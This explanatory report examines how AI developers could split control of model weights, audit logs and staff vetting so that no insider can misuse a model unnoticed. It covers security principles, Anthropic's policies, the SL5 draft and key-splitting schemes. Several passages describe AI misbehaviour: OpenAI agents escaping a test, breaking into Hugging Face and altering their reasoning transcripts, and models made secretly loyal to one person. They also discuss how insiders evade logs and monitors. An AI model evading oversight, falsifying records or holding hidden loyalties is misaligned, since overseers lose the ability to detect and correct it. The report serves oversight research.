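# Dividing control of model weights, audit logs and personnel vetting at AI developers

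## Which powers would be divided, and what is the danger in combining them?

Security staff at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic guard AI models against theft. This involves three powers: controlling the model itself, controlling the records of who used it, and deciding who gets access. In most companies, all three fall under one security chief or, failing that, one chief executive. Dividing these powers would give each to a separate body, so that nobody inside the company, including its leaders and security chief, could misuse a model without somebody else being able to find out.

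### The three powers

A trained AI model is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers, called model weights, that are learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, focused on protecting weights from theft because a thief who has them can skip the data, engineering and computing power that training requires. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) for models of that time, and needs to know the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. The company can refuse requests and watch for abuse when people use the model through its own service, but it can't do so when a thief runs a private copy.

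Weight custody is control over where the weights are stored and over the keys and approvals needed to copy, move, change or run them. Such control is feasible because a company can keep weights on a few secured servers. In a later report, RAND contrasted them with algorithmic insights, which leak through conversations and visible screens. Most employees never need to read the weight file, because they can use the model by sending it questions. The right to run a model is therefore separate from the right to copy it. When the concern is misuse by insiders, control over running the model matters at least as much, because a chief executive who wanted to use the company's best model for a secret purpose would not have to steal the weights.

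An audit log records who did what to a system and when, so that others can check later. For model weights, it would cover who copied them, who ran them and who changed the permissions. Control of the log includes control of its settings, because someone who cannot delete entries may still be able to decide which events the system records.

Vetting means investigating people to decide whether they may have, or keep, sensitive access, so it continues after they are hired. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarised a Financial Times investigation and a securities filing in which Anthropic described applicants who use false identities. Anthropic also warned in the filing that foreign states and competitors could pressure staff after they join. It now employs people with US intelligence backgrounds to look for such risks among its own employees.

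Developers publish little about who holds each power. In a typical technology company, infrastructure or security engineers run the storage and hold the keys, a security operations team collects the logs, and a corporate security department vets people together with human resources and lawyers. Public reports about AI developers roughly fit this pattern. Constantin reported that OpenAI's global head of corporate security is an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years. A different executive, who oversees product development, recently took charge of securing the company's internal systems, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The departments vary, but they all ultimately report to the chief executive, who is also an insider, since security specialists use that word for anyone with authorized access, from a contractor upwards.

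### Four rules from security engineering

In 1975 the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder noted in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that the biggest complication in a shared computer is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. Two of the eight design principles they offered bear directly on dividing power.

Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the access its job requires. At an airline, for example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings but cannot print the full passenger list, so a police request for that list has to go to a manager. The rule limits the damage from any one mistake or betrayal and leaves fewer suspects afterwards. For years, OpenAI's shared code store did not follow this rule. Former employees told reporters that anybody who could access the code could see the details of many projects unrelated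 to their own work. OpenAI responded that the weights are not in that store and that much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate stores with strict controls.

Separation of privilege is the rule that a protected action should need two or more independent keys or conditions. For example, a bank's safe-deposit box opens only when the customer and the bank each turn a key. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit the point to the computer scientist Roger Needham in 1973, argue that the security of a lock with one key depends on the trustworthiness of the person carrying it. If the lock needs two keys, the owner can put them in different places and make different programs, people or organizations responsible for them, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. Cryptographers have generalised the idea in the threshold scheme, which splits a key among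 n holders so that any k of them can use it and fewer cannot.

*Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, nominated separation of privilege as the most ignored of the paper's eight principles, because more than thirty years after the paper was published, every major operating system still had an all-powerful administrator account. Attackers nearly always target that account. Anyone who holds one on the machines that store both weights and logs has two of the three powers, even if the organisation formally assigns them to different people.

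Whereas the two keys control a single lock, separation of duties assigns the steps of a whole sensitive task to different people or bodies, so that none can complete and conceal a misuse alone. At a cinema, one employee sells the tickets and another tears them at the door. To pocket cash and let friends in without a ticket, the seller would need the help of the person at the door. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a guideline for state agencies, says that a wrongdoer has to collude with at least one other user, and that the second person also catches the first one's errors. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency NIST, applies the rule to security departments themselves, saying that staff who administer access should not also administer the audit.

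Dual authorization, or two-person control, requires two authorized people to approve an action before it can happen. Many clubs and charities, for example, require two signatures on cheques. NIST recommends dual authorization against insider threats but warns that the two people may collude, so organizations should consider rotating the duty. It also warns that waiting for a second approval can be dangerous when safety depends on an immediate response. For such cases, organizations set up emergency access, which lets someone bypass the normal approvals but triggers an alarm and a later review.

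### What each combination allows

A body that only has custody of the weights can misuse them, but the misuse will appear in a log that another body keeps. A body that only keeps the log can see a great deal but has no access to the weights. A body that only vets personnel can approve a bad candidate, but that person must still get access from the custodian and will still leave traces in the log.

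If the same people control the model weights and the audit logs, they can misuse the model without leaving a record. They can run it for a purpose nobody approved and then delete the log entries, or switch off logging beforehand. NIST warns of this risk when privileged users are themselves the subject of the audit, and letting the same people trade and keep the records contributed to some famous bank failures. Saltzer and Schroeder explained why computers make the problem worse. A burglar who forces open a flimsy filing cabinet leaves visible damage, but a skilled attacker inside a computer can undo the damage, including any record of tampering that the system stores internally. An administrator with authority over both the weights and the log would need little skill to do the same.

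Moving the log elsewhere solves only part of this problem. The same paper gives the example of a tactical plan, which its owners can replace if they learn that the enemy has seen it, so knowing about the loss is nearly as good as preventing it. But once a copy of the weights has left the building, the company cannot reverse the loss, even if it learns of it from a perfect log. A separate log is therefore most useful against slower misuse inside the company, such as a secret project on its own computers, which a reviewer could discover and stop. The log may deter a single act of copying but does little else against it, so preventing one requires a lock that the copier cannot open alone.

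A body that both vets personnel and has custody of the weights can choose its own keyholders. Suppose the rules require two keyholders to approve any copy of the weights. If the custodian also decides who qualifies, it can clear two loyal people and withdraw clearance from anyone who hesitates. An accurate log would then show two authorized people approving a request, and the reviewer would have to argue that an authorized act was wrong, which is much harder than spotting an unauthorized one. Saltzer and Schroeder considered a version of this problem when they asked whether a user called O'Hara could get at a certain file. One must check whether O'Hara has access, whether O'Hara can change the file's access rules, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. Vetting is one of these higher-level powers because it determines who can hold the keys.

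A body that controls both vetting and logging can watch staff and remove critics. Monitoring has a legitimate purpose. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, he had also used an internal AI tool to look up documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. A log of such searches could help expose a spy. The same log could also show which employee has been collecting evidence for a regulator. A body that also controls vetting could then dismiss that employee and call the matter a security breach.

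Outsiders have trouble telling these cases apart. That same month OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers said the company had put its corporate interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that OpenAI's stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator the company had brought in to investigate an incident. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone abused a log, and OpenAI may well be right. But OpenAI both made the accusation and ruled on it, and it did not say publicly what the violations were, so readers cannot judge.

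A body with all three powers faces no outside check, because it picks the people, lets them use the weights and keeps the only record of what they did. A board member or government inspector can still ask questions, but must rely on the body under suspicion for answers. This worries people who study how a small group could use AI to seize power, including those at the research organisation Forethought.

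### Two approvers and two bodies

A company may already require two people to approve any movement of the weights. This stops a lone thief, a blackmailed engineer, a hacked account and many mistakes, but it does not stop someone both approvers work for.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of two approvers, deciding alone, would refuse an improper request half the time. If they decide independently, at least one will refuse three times out of four. But if one boss appointed both, can dismiss both, and has assured both that the request is fine, their decisions are close to a single decision, and the chance of a refusal falls towards one half. If the boss can also replace whoever refuses and ask again, it falls towards zero. In the 1975 argument, the second key is valuable because no single breach of trust can open the lock, and a shared boss removes that protection because the boss's breach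 alone is enough.

Dividing control between two bodies with different bosses is different from requiring two approvers within one body. The bodies are separate only if nobody can dismiss, cut the funding of or overrule the heads of both. By that test, a log team whose manager reports to the security chief is only a second approver, even if it calls itself independent. A developer can also use both designs. A separate custodian can require two of its own staff to sign off, which protects it from theft by insiders, while the other body guards against abuse by the custodian itself.

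Separate bodies can still fail, mainly through collusion or capture. Collusion is secret cooperation between people or bodies that are meant to check each other. Capture occurs when a checking body comes to serve the interests of those it is meant to check. It can happen without a conspiracy and can develop slowly through hiring, habit or money.

### The dilemma

Stronger security protects a developer against spies and thieves, but it can also give the people in charge of security more power. The usual measures are to give fewer people access, monitor those who have it, and investigate staff more closely. Restricting access leaves fewer colleagues who might notice a misuse ordered from the top, and monitoring and investigations give those in charge of security more leverage over everyone else.

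Developers and their advisers have mostly framed the problem as theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security aim as protecting weights "from being illicitly obtained". RAND limited its study to theft, copying and mimicry, but noted that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its own organization. Saltzer and Schroeder took a similar approach long before, defining an unauthorized use as one contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information. Under that definition, the controller can do nothing unauthorized. By contrast, Toh (2026) argued in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors.

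Weakening security would not solve the danger of combining these powers. Broad access at OpenAI let employees look into one another's projects, which provided some check, but some of them complained that foreign governments could exploit that access relatively easily. Poor logs would also help a leader intent on misuse as much as they would help a spy.

There is stronger evidence for the danger of espionage than for the danger from a company's own leaders. The evidence for espionage includes criminal charges, a securities filing and years of staff complaints. The concern about leaders rests mostly on reasoning about what their powers would allow, although misuse by people who control the audit log is also the kind least likely to be discovered.

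## What has been proposed for AI developers, and what do they do now?

RAND's 2024 report, which later plans build on, identified 38 ways of stealing model weights and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer could withstand. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL5 should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, authorize fewer people to access the weights, harden the interfaces through which staff use the model, and set up a programme against insider threats. A single security chief could carry out all of these measures and would gain power by doing so.

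### Security against the company's own leaders

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by Forethought, examines how a company head, a head of state or a general could seize power with AI systems that surpass the best human experts at hacking, weapons design and strategy. Two of the routes it describes run through an AI developer. A chief executive could direct the company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to one person, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Alternatively, a few executives could demand exclusive access to the most capable model, giving security as the reason. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try either route, but they think the danger is serious enough to guard against anyway.

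They regard senior executives as the most significant threat, because executives may already have the permissions they would need, or can demand them. Security therefore has to hold against the most senior people in the company. Most of the concrete measures they propose address the risk that an executive might use a model without guardrails or tamper with a model that other people will trust.

A model without guardrails carries out requests that the public version would refuse. Davidson and colleagues suggest that staff should reach such a model only through an interface that logs and monitors what they do, or only with the permission of several parties. Better still, a company could avoid training one, or make one only when a particular test requires it and delete it afterwards. However, researchers constantly fine-tune models, which means training them further to adjust them, and any round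 of fine-tuning might remove the guardrails. Restricting access to one such model is no use if dozens of researchers can make another. Davidson and colleagues mention logging all fine-tuning or automatically testing each model afterwards, but they admit that a model might be fine-tuned to pass the test without having guardrails, and they say the problem needs more research.

One proposal for preventing tampering is to separate duties between stages of development. One team might write the specification of how the model should behave, another the general-purpose code that turns a specification into training data, a third might produce the data for this particular model, and a fourth might train it. Someone on only one of these teams would find it much harder to insert a secret loyalty. Different human teams would keep control of different stages even when AI can do all the work. More than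 one person would also review all the code used in development, although two people could still conspire to write and approve the same malicious code.

The last measure is a digital fingerprint of the weights. Right after training, a program computes a short number from the whole weight file, and in practice any later change to the file produces a different number. If the company keeps the number in several safe places, a person who alters the model would also have to alter every copy to hide the change. This takes few resources and works well against tampering after training. It does not detect a loyalty that somebody put in during training, because the fingerprint would be computed from the already corrupted model. Legitimate updates also change the number, so somebody must have the authority to register a new one, and that person could register a bad model.

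None of this gives weight custody, audit logs and vetting to separate bodies. The same chief executive could employ all four development teams, appoint everyone whose permission the rules require, and decide who reads the logs. Davidson and colleagues do want to involve people the chief executive does not control. They call for strong, independent boards with oversight authority. They also want developers to tell trusted outsiders who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much computing power, at least in high-stakes work such as AI research, and to publish redacted versions of this information. The company would still create the records, but outsiders would see them too.

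An experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) provides some evidence that this kind of access matters. They trained a model with a hidden objective and asked teams of auditors to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, and a team that could only question the model did not. An inspector who can only question a model would probably struggle to find a secret loyalty.

Logging helps mainly when misuse takes many requests, because reviewers then have time to notice a pattern, but a single bad response from a military system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Courts can also subpoena detailed logs, which gives companies a commercial reason to dislike them. And a leader could remove many of the safeguards. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that safeguards are harder to remove when colleagues understand their purpose and they cause little friction, and that no one person can remove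 government oversight. This seems right, but it means that the internal measures depend a good deal on the external ones.

### The SL5 draft standard

The most detailed plan for securing weights comes from the SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. The institute said in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice fell short of SL5 and that developers would probably automate AI research before they reached it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

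*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published as a first draft in March, proposes defences against a state-backed attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and up to $1 billion. The model weights would sit in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection, and a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth would keep a thief from copying them quickly even if every other defence failed. Only tested and signed code could run in an enclave. Two authorized people would have to be present at all times in the hardened rooms that house the network.

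The draft requires dual authorization for weight operations, and at least one of the two people must hold the highest of five personnel tiers, which range from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. A company could enforce the rule with approval software or by splitting a cryptographic secret between the two people. Thiergart and colleagues justify the rule partly on the grounds that a company cannot investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can, so it should not rely on any one employee.

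Their vetting rules imitate US security clearances. Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, the long US government questionnaire for clearance applicants. People in the two highest tiers also go through interviews, as do their referees. The company repeats the screening every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest, and again after a worrying event or a move to a more sensitive job.

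These measures would make it very hard for a lone thief to succeed, but they would do much less to restrain the person in charge of security. The dual authorization rule does not prevent both approvers from working for the same chief. The draft also lets the company's own chief security officer or a site security manager accredit its secure facilities, while the intelligence community rules on which the draft draws give that job to a government official.

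The draft also brings vetting and monitoring closer together. Its insider-threat programme coordinates information security, personnel security, physical security, lawyers and human resources, and can suspend a person's access when warning signs appear. This coordination is useful because an investigator who sees only computer logs will miss other clues. NIST, whose catalogue the draft adapts, cites evidence that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some insider crimes. But a safety researcher in open conflict with management may look much like a disgruntled employee. NIST wants lawyers involved because of privacy concerns, but the company's own lawyers represent the company, so they are poorly placed to protect that researcher from it.

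The draft SL5 standard has no separate section on audit logs. Its ten families of controls run from access control to system integrity, but they do not include NIST's family on audit and accountability. The draft's limited scope may explain the omission. It is a partial overlay, meaning a set of additions to existing federal controls, and it covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still gave the version as 0.1 after an update on June 4. The full standard will build on US government baselines for high-security systems, and those baselines already include audit rules. An outside body to hold the logs would also take a long time to set up, so there is a case for adding it to the early requirements.

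Who served on the task force may help explain the emphasis. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, among others, and note that those listed don't necessarily endorse everything in the document. These people know best how to keep spies out, but they are less obvious choices to design a check on chief security officers.

The draft expresses doubt that private vetting is good enough against a hostile state, and it leaves open whether governments should help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. If a government agency decided who could be a custodian, the company would lose part of its control over vetting. The purpose would be to get better information about spies, but the change would also make it harder for a chief executive to choose loyal keyholders.

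Vendors have begun to offer products for parts of this division of control. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reported that OPAQUE had published a "Weight Custody Manifest", which ties a model to approved machines. The product is a proposal for now, because its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips. Whoever approves the machines would still decide where the model could run.

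### What Anthropic has committed to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, includes the idea of restraining the company's own chief executive, but only as advice to the industry. For each level of AI capability, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and, in a separate column, what it thinks every leading developer should do.

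The relevant entry concerns AI that can automate research in key fields, including AI itself. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles from its earlier level and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic announced in a securities filing in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Once the threshold is met, according to the industry column, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy, with "compartmentalization, controls and/or monitoring" to stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around it.

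The "and/or" means a company could satisfy the recommendation with monitoring alone. Monitoring restrains a chief executive only if the people who do it can safely report what they see.

Anthropic declines to bind itself to the industry column on the grounds that the overall risk depends on every developer. If careful companies paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a serious argument against an expensive unilateral pause, but a much weaker one against a rule that the chief executive may not run an unguarded model without someone else's consent. Such a rule would slow the company very little and give competitors almost no advantage. Anthropic does accept some conditional obligations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will require a strong argument along the lines of the industry column and will delay development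 if necessary. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have strong protections, it will match or exceed them.

In its own column, Anthropic aims to have comprehensive, centralised records of all its critical AI development work by January 1, 2027, which it calls "eyes on everything", and to have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. The policy also includes a search for training data or processes that do not fit the company's published constitution, which describes how its models should behave. Such a search might reveal somebody inserting a secret loyalty into a model.

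The published goal does not specify who will keep these records, who may change what they cover, or who will receive findings about executives. Those details determine whether the project acts as a check on leaders or gives them a better way to watch everyone else. Centralised records are easier to search and harder for an ordinary employee to evade, but they are also easier for one person to control.

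The AI reviewers may also be unreliable. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported on a briefing by two researchers from the think tank GovAI about an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam Manning told reporters that the agents had tried to hide what they had done and alter the transcripts of their reasoning. Alan Chan described the AI tools that investigators used to go through the agents' records as "super, super unreliable". A human insider could also try to hide their actions and alter records, probably with AI help, and the reviewing software would need to be much better than those tools to catch it.

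The same incident showed that developers do run models without guardrails, the practice that worried Davidson and colleagues. OpenAI acknowledged that it had deliberately left its safeguards off during the test. Anthropic made a similar admission about Claude models that hacked three companies in its own testing. Chan thought that models inside AI companies often run without the safeguards that the public versions have. Cyber testing is a legitimate reason for this, since testers need to know what a model can do without safeguards. But it means that employees have access to unguarded models in their ordinary work, and misuse would be harder to spot among plenty of legitimate use.

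After these incidents, Anthropic extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It is also building controls to stop employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker protections. A control against accidents can let people who know what they are doing turn it off, but a control against deliberate misuse cannot safely let one person do so alone.

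Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers monitoring and weight security together, in an appendix on how the company watches internal use and blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic also argues in the report that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Secret loyalties seem to belong to that category, so an outsider with access to the training records should check this claim.

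Anthropic has built something close to the fingerprint check. In October it reported that it had a prototype, running on its live systems, that confirms a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began cryptographically signing all internal traffic to and from its models, which caught one rare and harmless glitch. In principle, an outside body could receive the same confirmation, which would make it harder to swap in a tampered model unnoticed.

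### Insiders, contractors and cloud companies

Much of Anthropic's current security comes from a set of protections called ASL-3, which it introduced in May 2025 and has promised to maintain or improve. The controls it listed at the time included two-person approval for access to the model weights. That same month, it narrowed the range of attackers the protections must stop. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

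Anthropic reasoned that, for biological and chemical weapons, the main danger comes from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the public safeguards is more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so in its view they add little to the risk. For automated AI research, the company was more worried about sabotage by AI systems than about stolen weights. This reasoning is reasonable for theft, but it does not address the risk from an executive who has no need to steal anything.

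A developer can lose control over how its models are used even if nobody takes the weights, as happened at Anthropic in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets its holder send requests to a model. They used several models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which for about two weeks was available by this route without the filters that block biological weapons requests. The route had been open for several weeks when an outside tip alerted Anthropic, which then contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors had no power over Anthropic's monitoring, and people who did could presumably have continued for longer.

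Cloud companies host model weights, so custody is already less concentrated than a developer's organisation chart would suggest. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* led to an argument about the risk that these companies would steal the weights. A defender of Anthropic doubted that cloud firms have teams whose job is to steal from partners with their executives' approval, and considered that threat outside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) since the change of May 2025. The critic disagreed. A host that controls the machines could in theory also act as a check on Anthropic, by refusing an improper request or keeping its own record of where the weights go, though neither side discussed this. That check may weaken because Anthropic is building more data centres of its own, and it added goals on physical security in October for the same reason.

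### Who hears about a problem

Anthropic gives responsibility for its policy to a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who approves decisions about developing and releasing models. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, choosing between the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the possible recipients. The reporting rule does not require this for a complaint about the chief executive, although the board receives quarterly updates on all reports. Anthropic also promises to show the full text of its risk reports to at least 200 employees, which makes it harder for a small group to conceal a danger.

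The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is outside Anthropic's ordinary management chain, chooses some of the company's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an external review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewer. The reviewer may not have a financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend on Anthropic and similar companies for its survival. It must not disclose confidential information but may otherwise publish what it likes, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

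Current practice falls somewhat short of what has been proposed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any of it, but Anthropic redacted nothing and METR kept all its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future, and Anthropic has since promised to embed independent evaluators with deeper access. For this review, however, the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Reviewers who see only a company's own report can test its reasoning, but they have little chance of discovering a use of the models that the company left out.

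### Other developers and the law

The frameworks that other leading developers published in 2025 also kept the main decisions inside the company. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the leadership decided, and a board committee oversaw the process. Google DeepMind expressed its security goals as RAND levels, which measure how well defences resist attackers but do not cover who controls them. Meta planned to limit access to a small number of experts if a model reached its highest risk category, which would help against theft but not against misuse by the company's leaders.

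The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with its AI Act, goes a little further towards separation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to protect unreleased weights against insiders as well as outsiders, to check the backgrounds of people who could reach the weights, and to audit access regularly. The code also bars the executive who monitors the most serious risks from running the research or product work that may create them. However, that executive and the people who run that work can still report to the same chief executive.

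From January 1, 2027, the US state of Illinois will require large developers to protect model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorized access, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. The addition of tampering is useful because it could cover an insider who alters a model without copying it. But whether access counts as unauthorized again depends on who has the power to authorize it.

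### The Grok prompt changes

Two episodes in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show how an insider can change a model's behaviour without altering its weights. Both involved the system prompt, the instructions that xAI's chatbot Grok receives before each conversation. In February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and the company reversed it.

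On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The person had bypassed the company's existing review process for such changes. xAI promised to add checks so that no employee could alter the prompt without review, to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and to publish the prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website.

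Publication is the most interesting of these measures because it gives outsiders a record to compare with the chatbot's behaviour, but xAI decides what to publish. The company also investigated itself, and its statement did not identify the person responsible or explain how that person got past the review. Readers therefore could not tell whether the new checks would have stopped someone senior enough to waive them. Both changes came to light because members of the public were using Grok and noticed, but they could not have noticed someone using the model privately inside the company.

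## How can control of the weights be shared between bodies?

A company can encrypt its stored weights using two keys. A program encrypts the weight file with a data key, a long random number without which nobody can read the file. A master key then encrypts the data key. The encrypted data key can be stored beside the file, since it is useless on its own. The master key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without revealing it. To load the model, a server sends the encrypted data key to the module, which decrypts and returns it if the request meets the rules. RAND recommends encrypting weights both in storage and in transit, with hardware-based encryption for the stored copies.

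Two bodies can share control of a model's weights by sharing the master encryption key, which is short and so much easier to share than a weights file of several terabytes. Whoever controls that key controls every encrypted copy of the model, including the backups.

### Splitting a key with Shamir's scheme

A crude way to share a cryptographic key is to cut it in half, but each holder can then guess the rest more easily, and the key is lost if either half goes missing. Padlocks are no better, as the textbook puzzle at the start of *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows. Eleven scientists want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

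Shamir's solution relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, whereas one point lies on many. The secret is the line's height at x = 0, and each holder receives the height at one other point.

Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A program picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line f(x) = 5 + 3x. It calculates modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. At x = 1 the line's value is 8. At x = 2 it is 11, which becomes 0, and at x = 3 it is 14, which becomes 3. The three shares are therefore 8, 0 and 3.

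If the second and third holders meet, they see that the line rises by 3 in one step. With this slope, going back two steps from the second holder's 0 gives −6, which is 5 modulo 11, so the secret is 5. The first and second holders find a change of −8, which is also 3 modulo 11, and going back one step from the first holder's 8 gives 5. The first and third holders find a change of −5, which is 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so they get the same slope and secret.

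The first holder alone knows only that the line has the value 8 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8. If it were 1, the slope would be 7, and so on, with one slope for each of the eleven possible secrets. Because the program chose the slope at random, all eleven remain equally likely, and no amount of computing power would help the holder narrow them down. The method works the same way for real keys, with a much larger prime in place of 11. To require three holders instead of two, the program uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

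With five shares and a threshold of three, the holders can lose two shares and still recover the key, while a thief who steals two learns nothing about it. The holders can also refresh their shares by choosing a new line through the same secret. For example, the line 5 + 7x gives 1, 8 and 4. A thief who combined the first holder's old share with the second holder's new one would get 8 instead of 5. Refreshing therefore protects against a thief who steals shares slowly, provided the holders destroy their old ones.

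The developer must still decide who holds the shares. For a company that requires three shares to sign a cheque, Shamir suggested giving the president three, so that the president could sign alone. At an AI developer, the same arrangement would give the chief executive unilateral control. A threshold also counts shares regardless of who employs the holders. To require two bodies to act together, a developer could split the key into two parts that are both necessary, give one to each body, and let each body split its part among five staff, any three of whom could reconstruct it. One absent employee would not block either body, but each body would have a veto, which Shamir warned could paralyse a group.

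Somebody also has to generate the key and later reassemble it. In Shamir's cheque example, a machine rebuilds the key from three cards, signs, and destroys its copy. A person who had secretly altered the machine could keep that copy. Cryptographers have since developed ways for holders to use the key jointly without ever assembling it. These methods protect the master key, but the server must still have weights it can read.

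### Why weights are harder to guard than a key

A signing key can stay inside one small device that takes in a short message and returns a signature. The processors that run a model, however, need its weights in unencrypted form. Once two bodies have jointly unlocked the weights, a server administrator may therefore be able to copy them without holding any share of the decryption key.

Thousands of machines may use the weights every day. RAND noted that commercial models usually have to be available online at all times, which limits how far a company can isolate them. Nobody could assemble five keyholders every time a server restarts, so an automatic service has to release the keys instead. Whoever writes that service's rules therefore has much of the control over the weights.

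Stolen weights keep working and can't be revoked the way a stolen signing key can, by issuing a new key and telling everyone to reject the old one. Changing the weights' encryption key after a theft protects only the copies the thief has not yet read. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

The size of the weights helps the defender, because copying terabytes takes longer than copying a cryptographic key and is easier to detect on a network.

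### Releasing keys only to approved code

Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks its use for key AI components fourth in importance among its proposals. As a server starts, its hardware computes hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the software it loads, and a chip signs them with a key that the manufacturer built in. In a step called remote attestation, the server sends the signed report to the key service, which releases the data key only if the hashes match an approved list. The processor then decrypts the weights in a protected area of memory that even the server's administrator cannot read.

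Two bodies could share control of this process by each running a key service with its own list and its own part of the key. Both would have to approve each version of the software once, after which thousands of machines could start without anyone's involvement. This looks like the most practical way to share custody of weights in daily use.

This protection reduces performance only slightly. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives an overhead of under 7% for running a model with 8 billion parameters on Nvidia's system, and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Companies have begun to offer such services. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's version has a publicly verifiable policy listing the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its system prompt. Anthropic has published a design for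 running models in this protected way, known as confidential inference.

Sources differ on whether the technology is ready for the largest models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that it works for smaller models now, but that most implementations still protect only the main processor and not the graphics chips that do most of a model's computation. The survey describes Nvidia's protected graphics chips as practical for AI. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues write that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code, and that vendors do not claim their commercial products can withstand physical attack. The second limitation is serious if the suspect is the company that owns the building, because its staff can spend as long as they like with the machines.

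Shared control also depends on the people who make the chips and write the software built into them, because an attacker who alters a chip in the factory can bypass every later safeguard. Chip makers and cloud operators build the cloud versions together, so users rely on both, but at least these firms do not report to the developer's chief executive.

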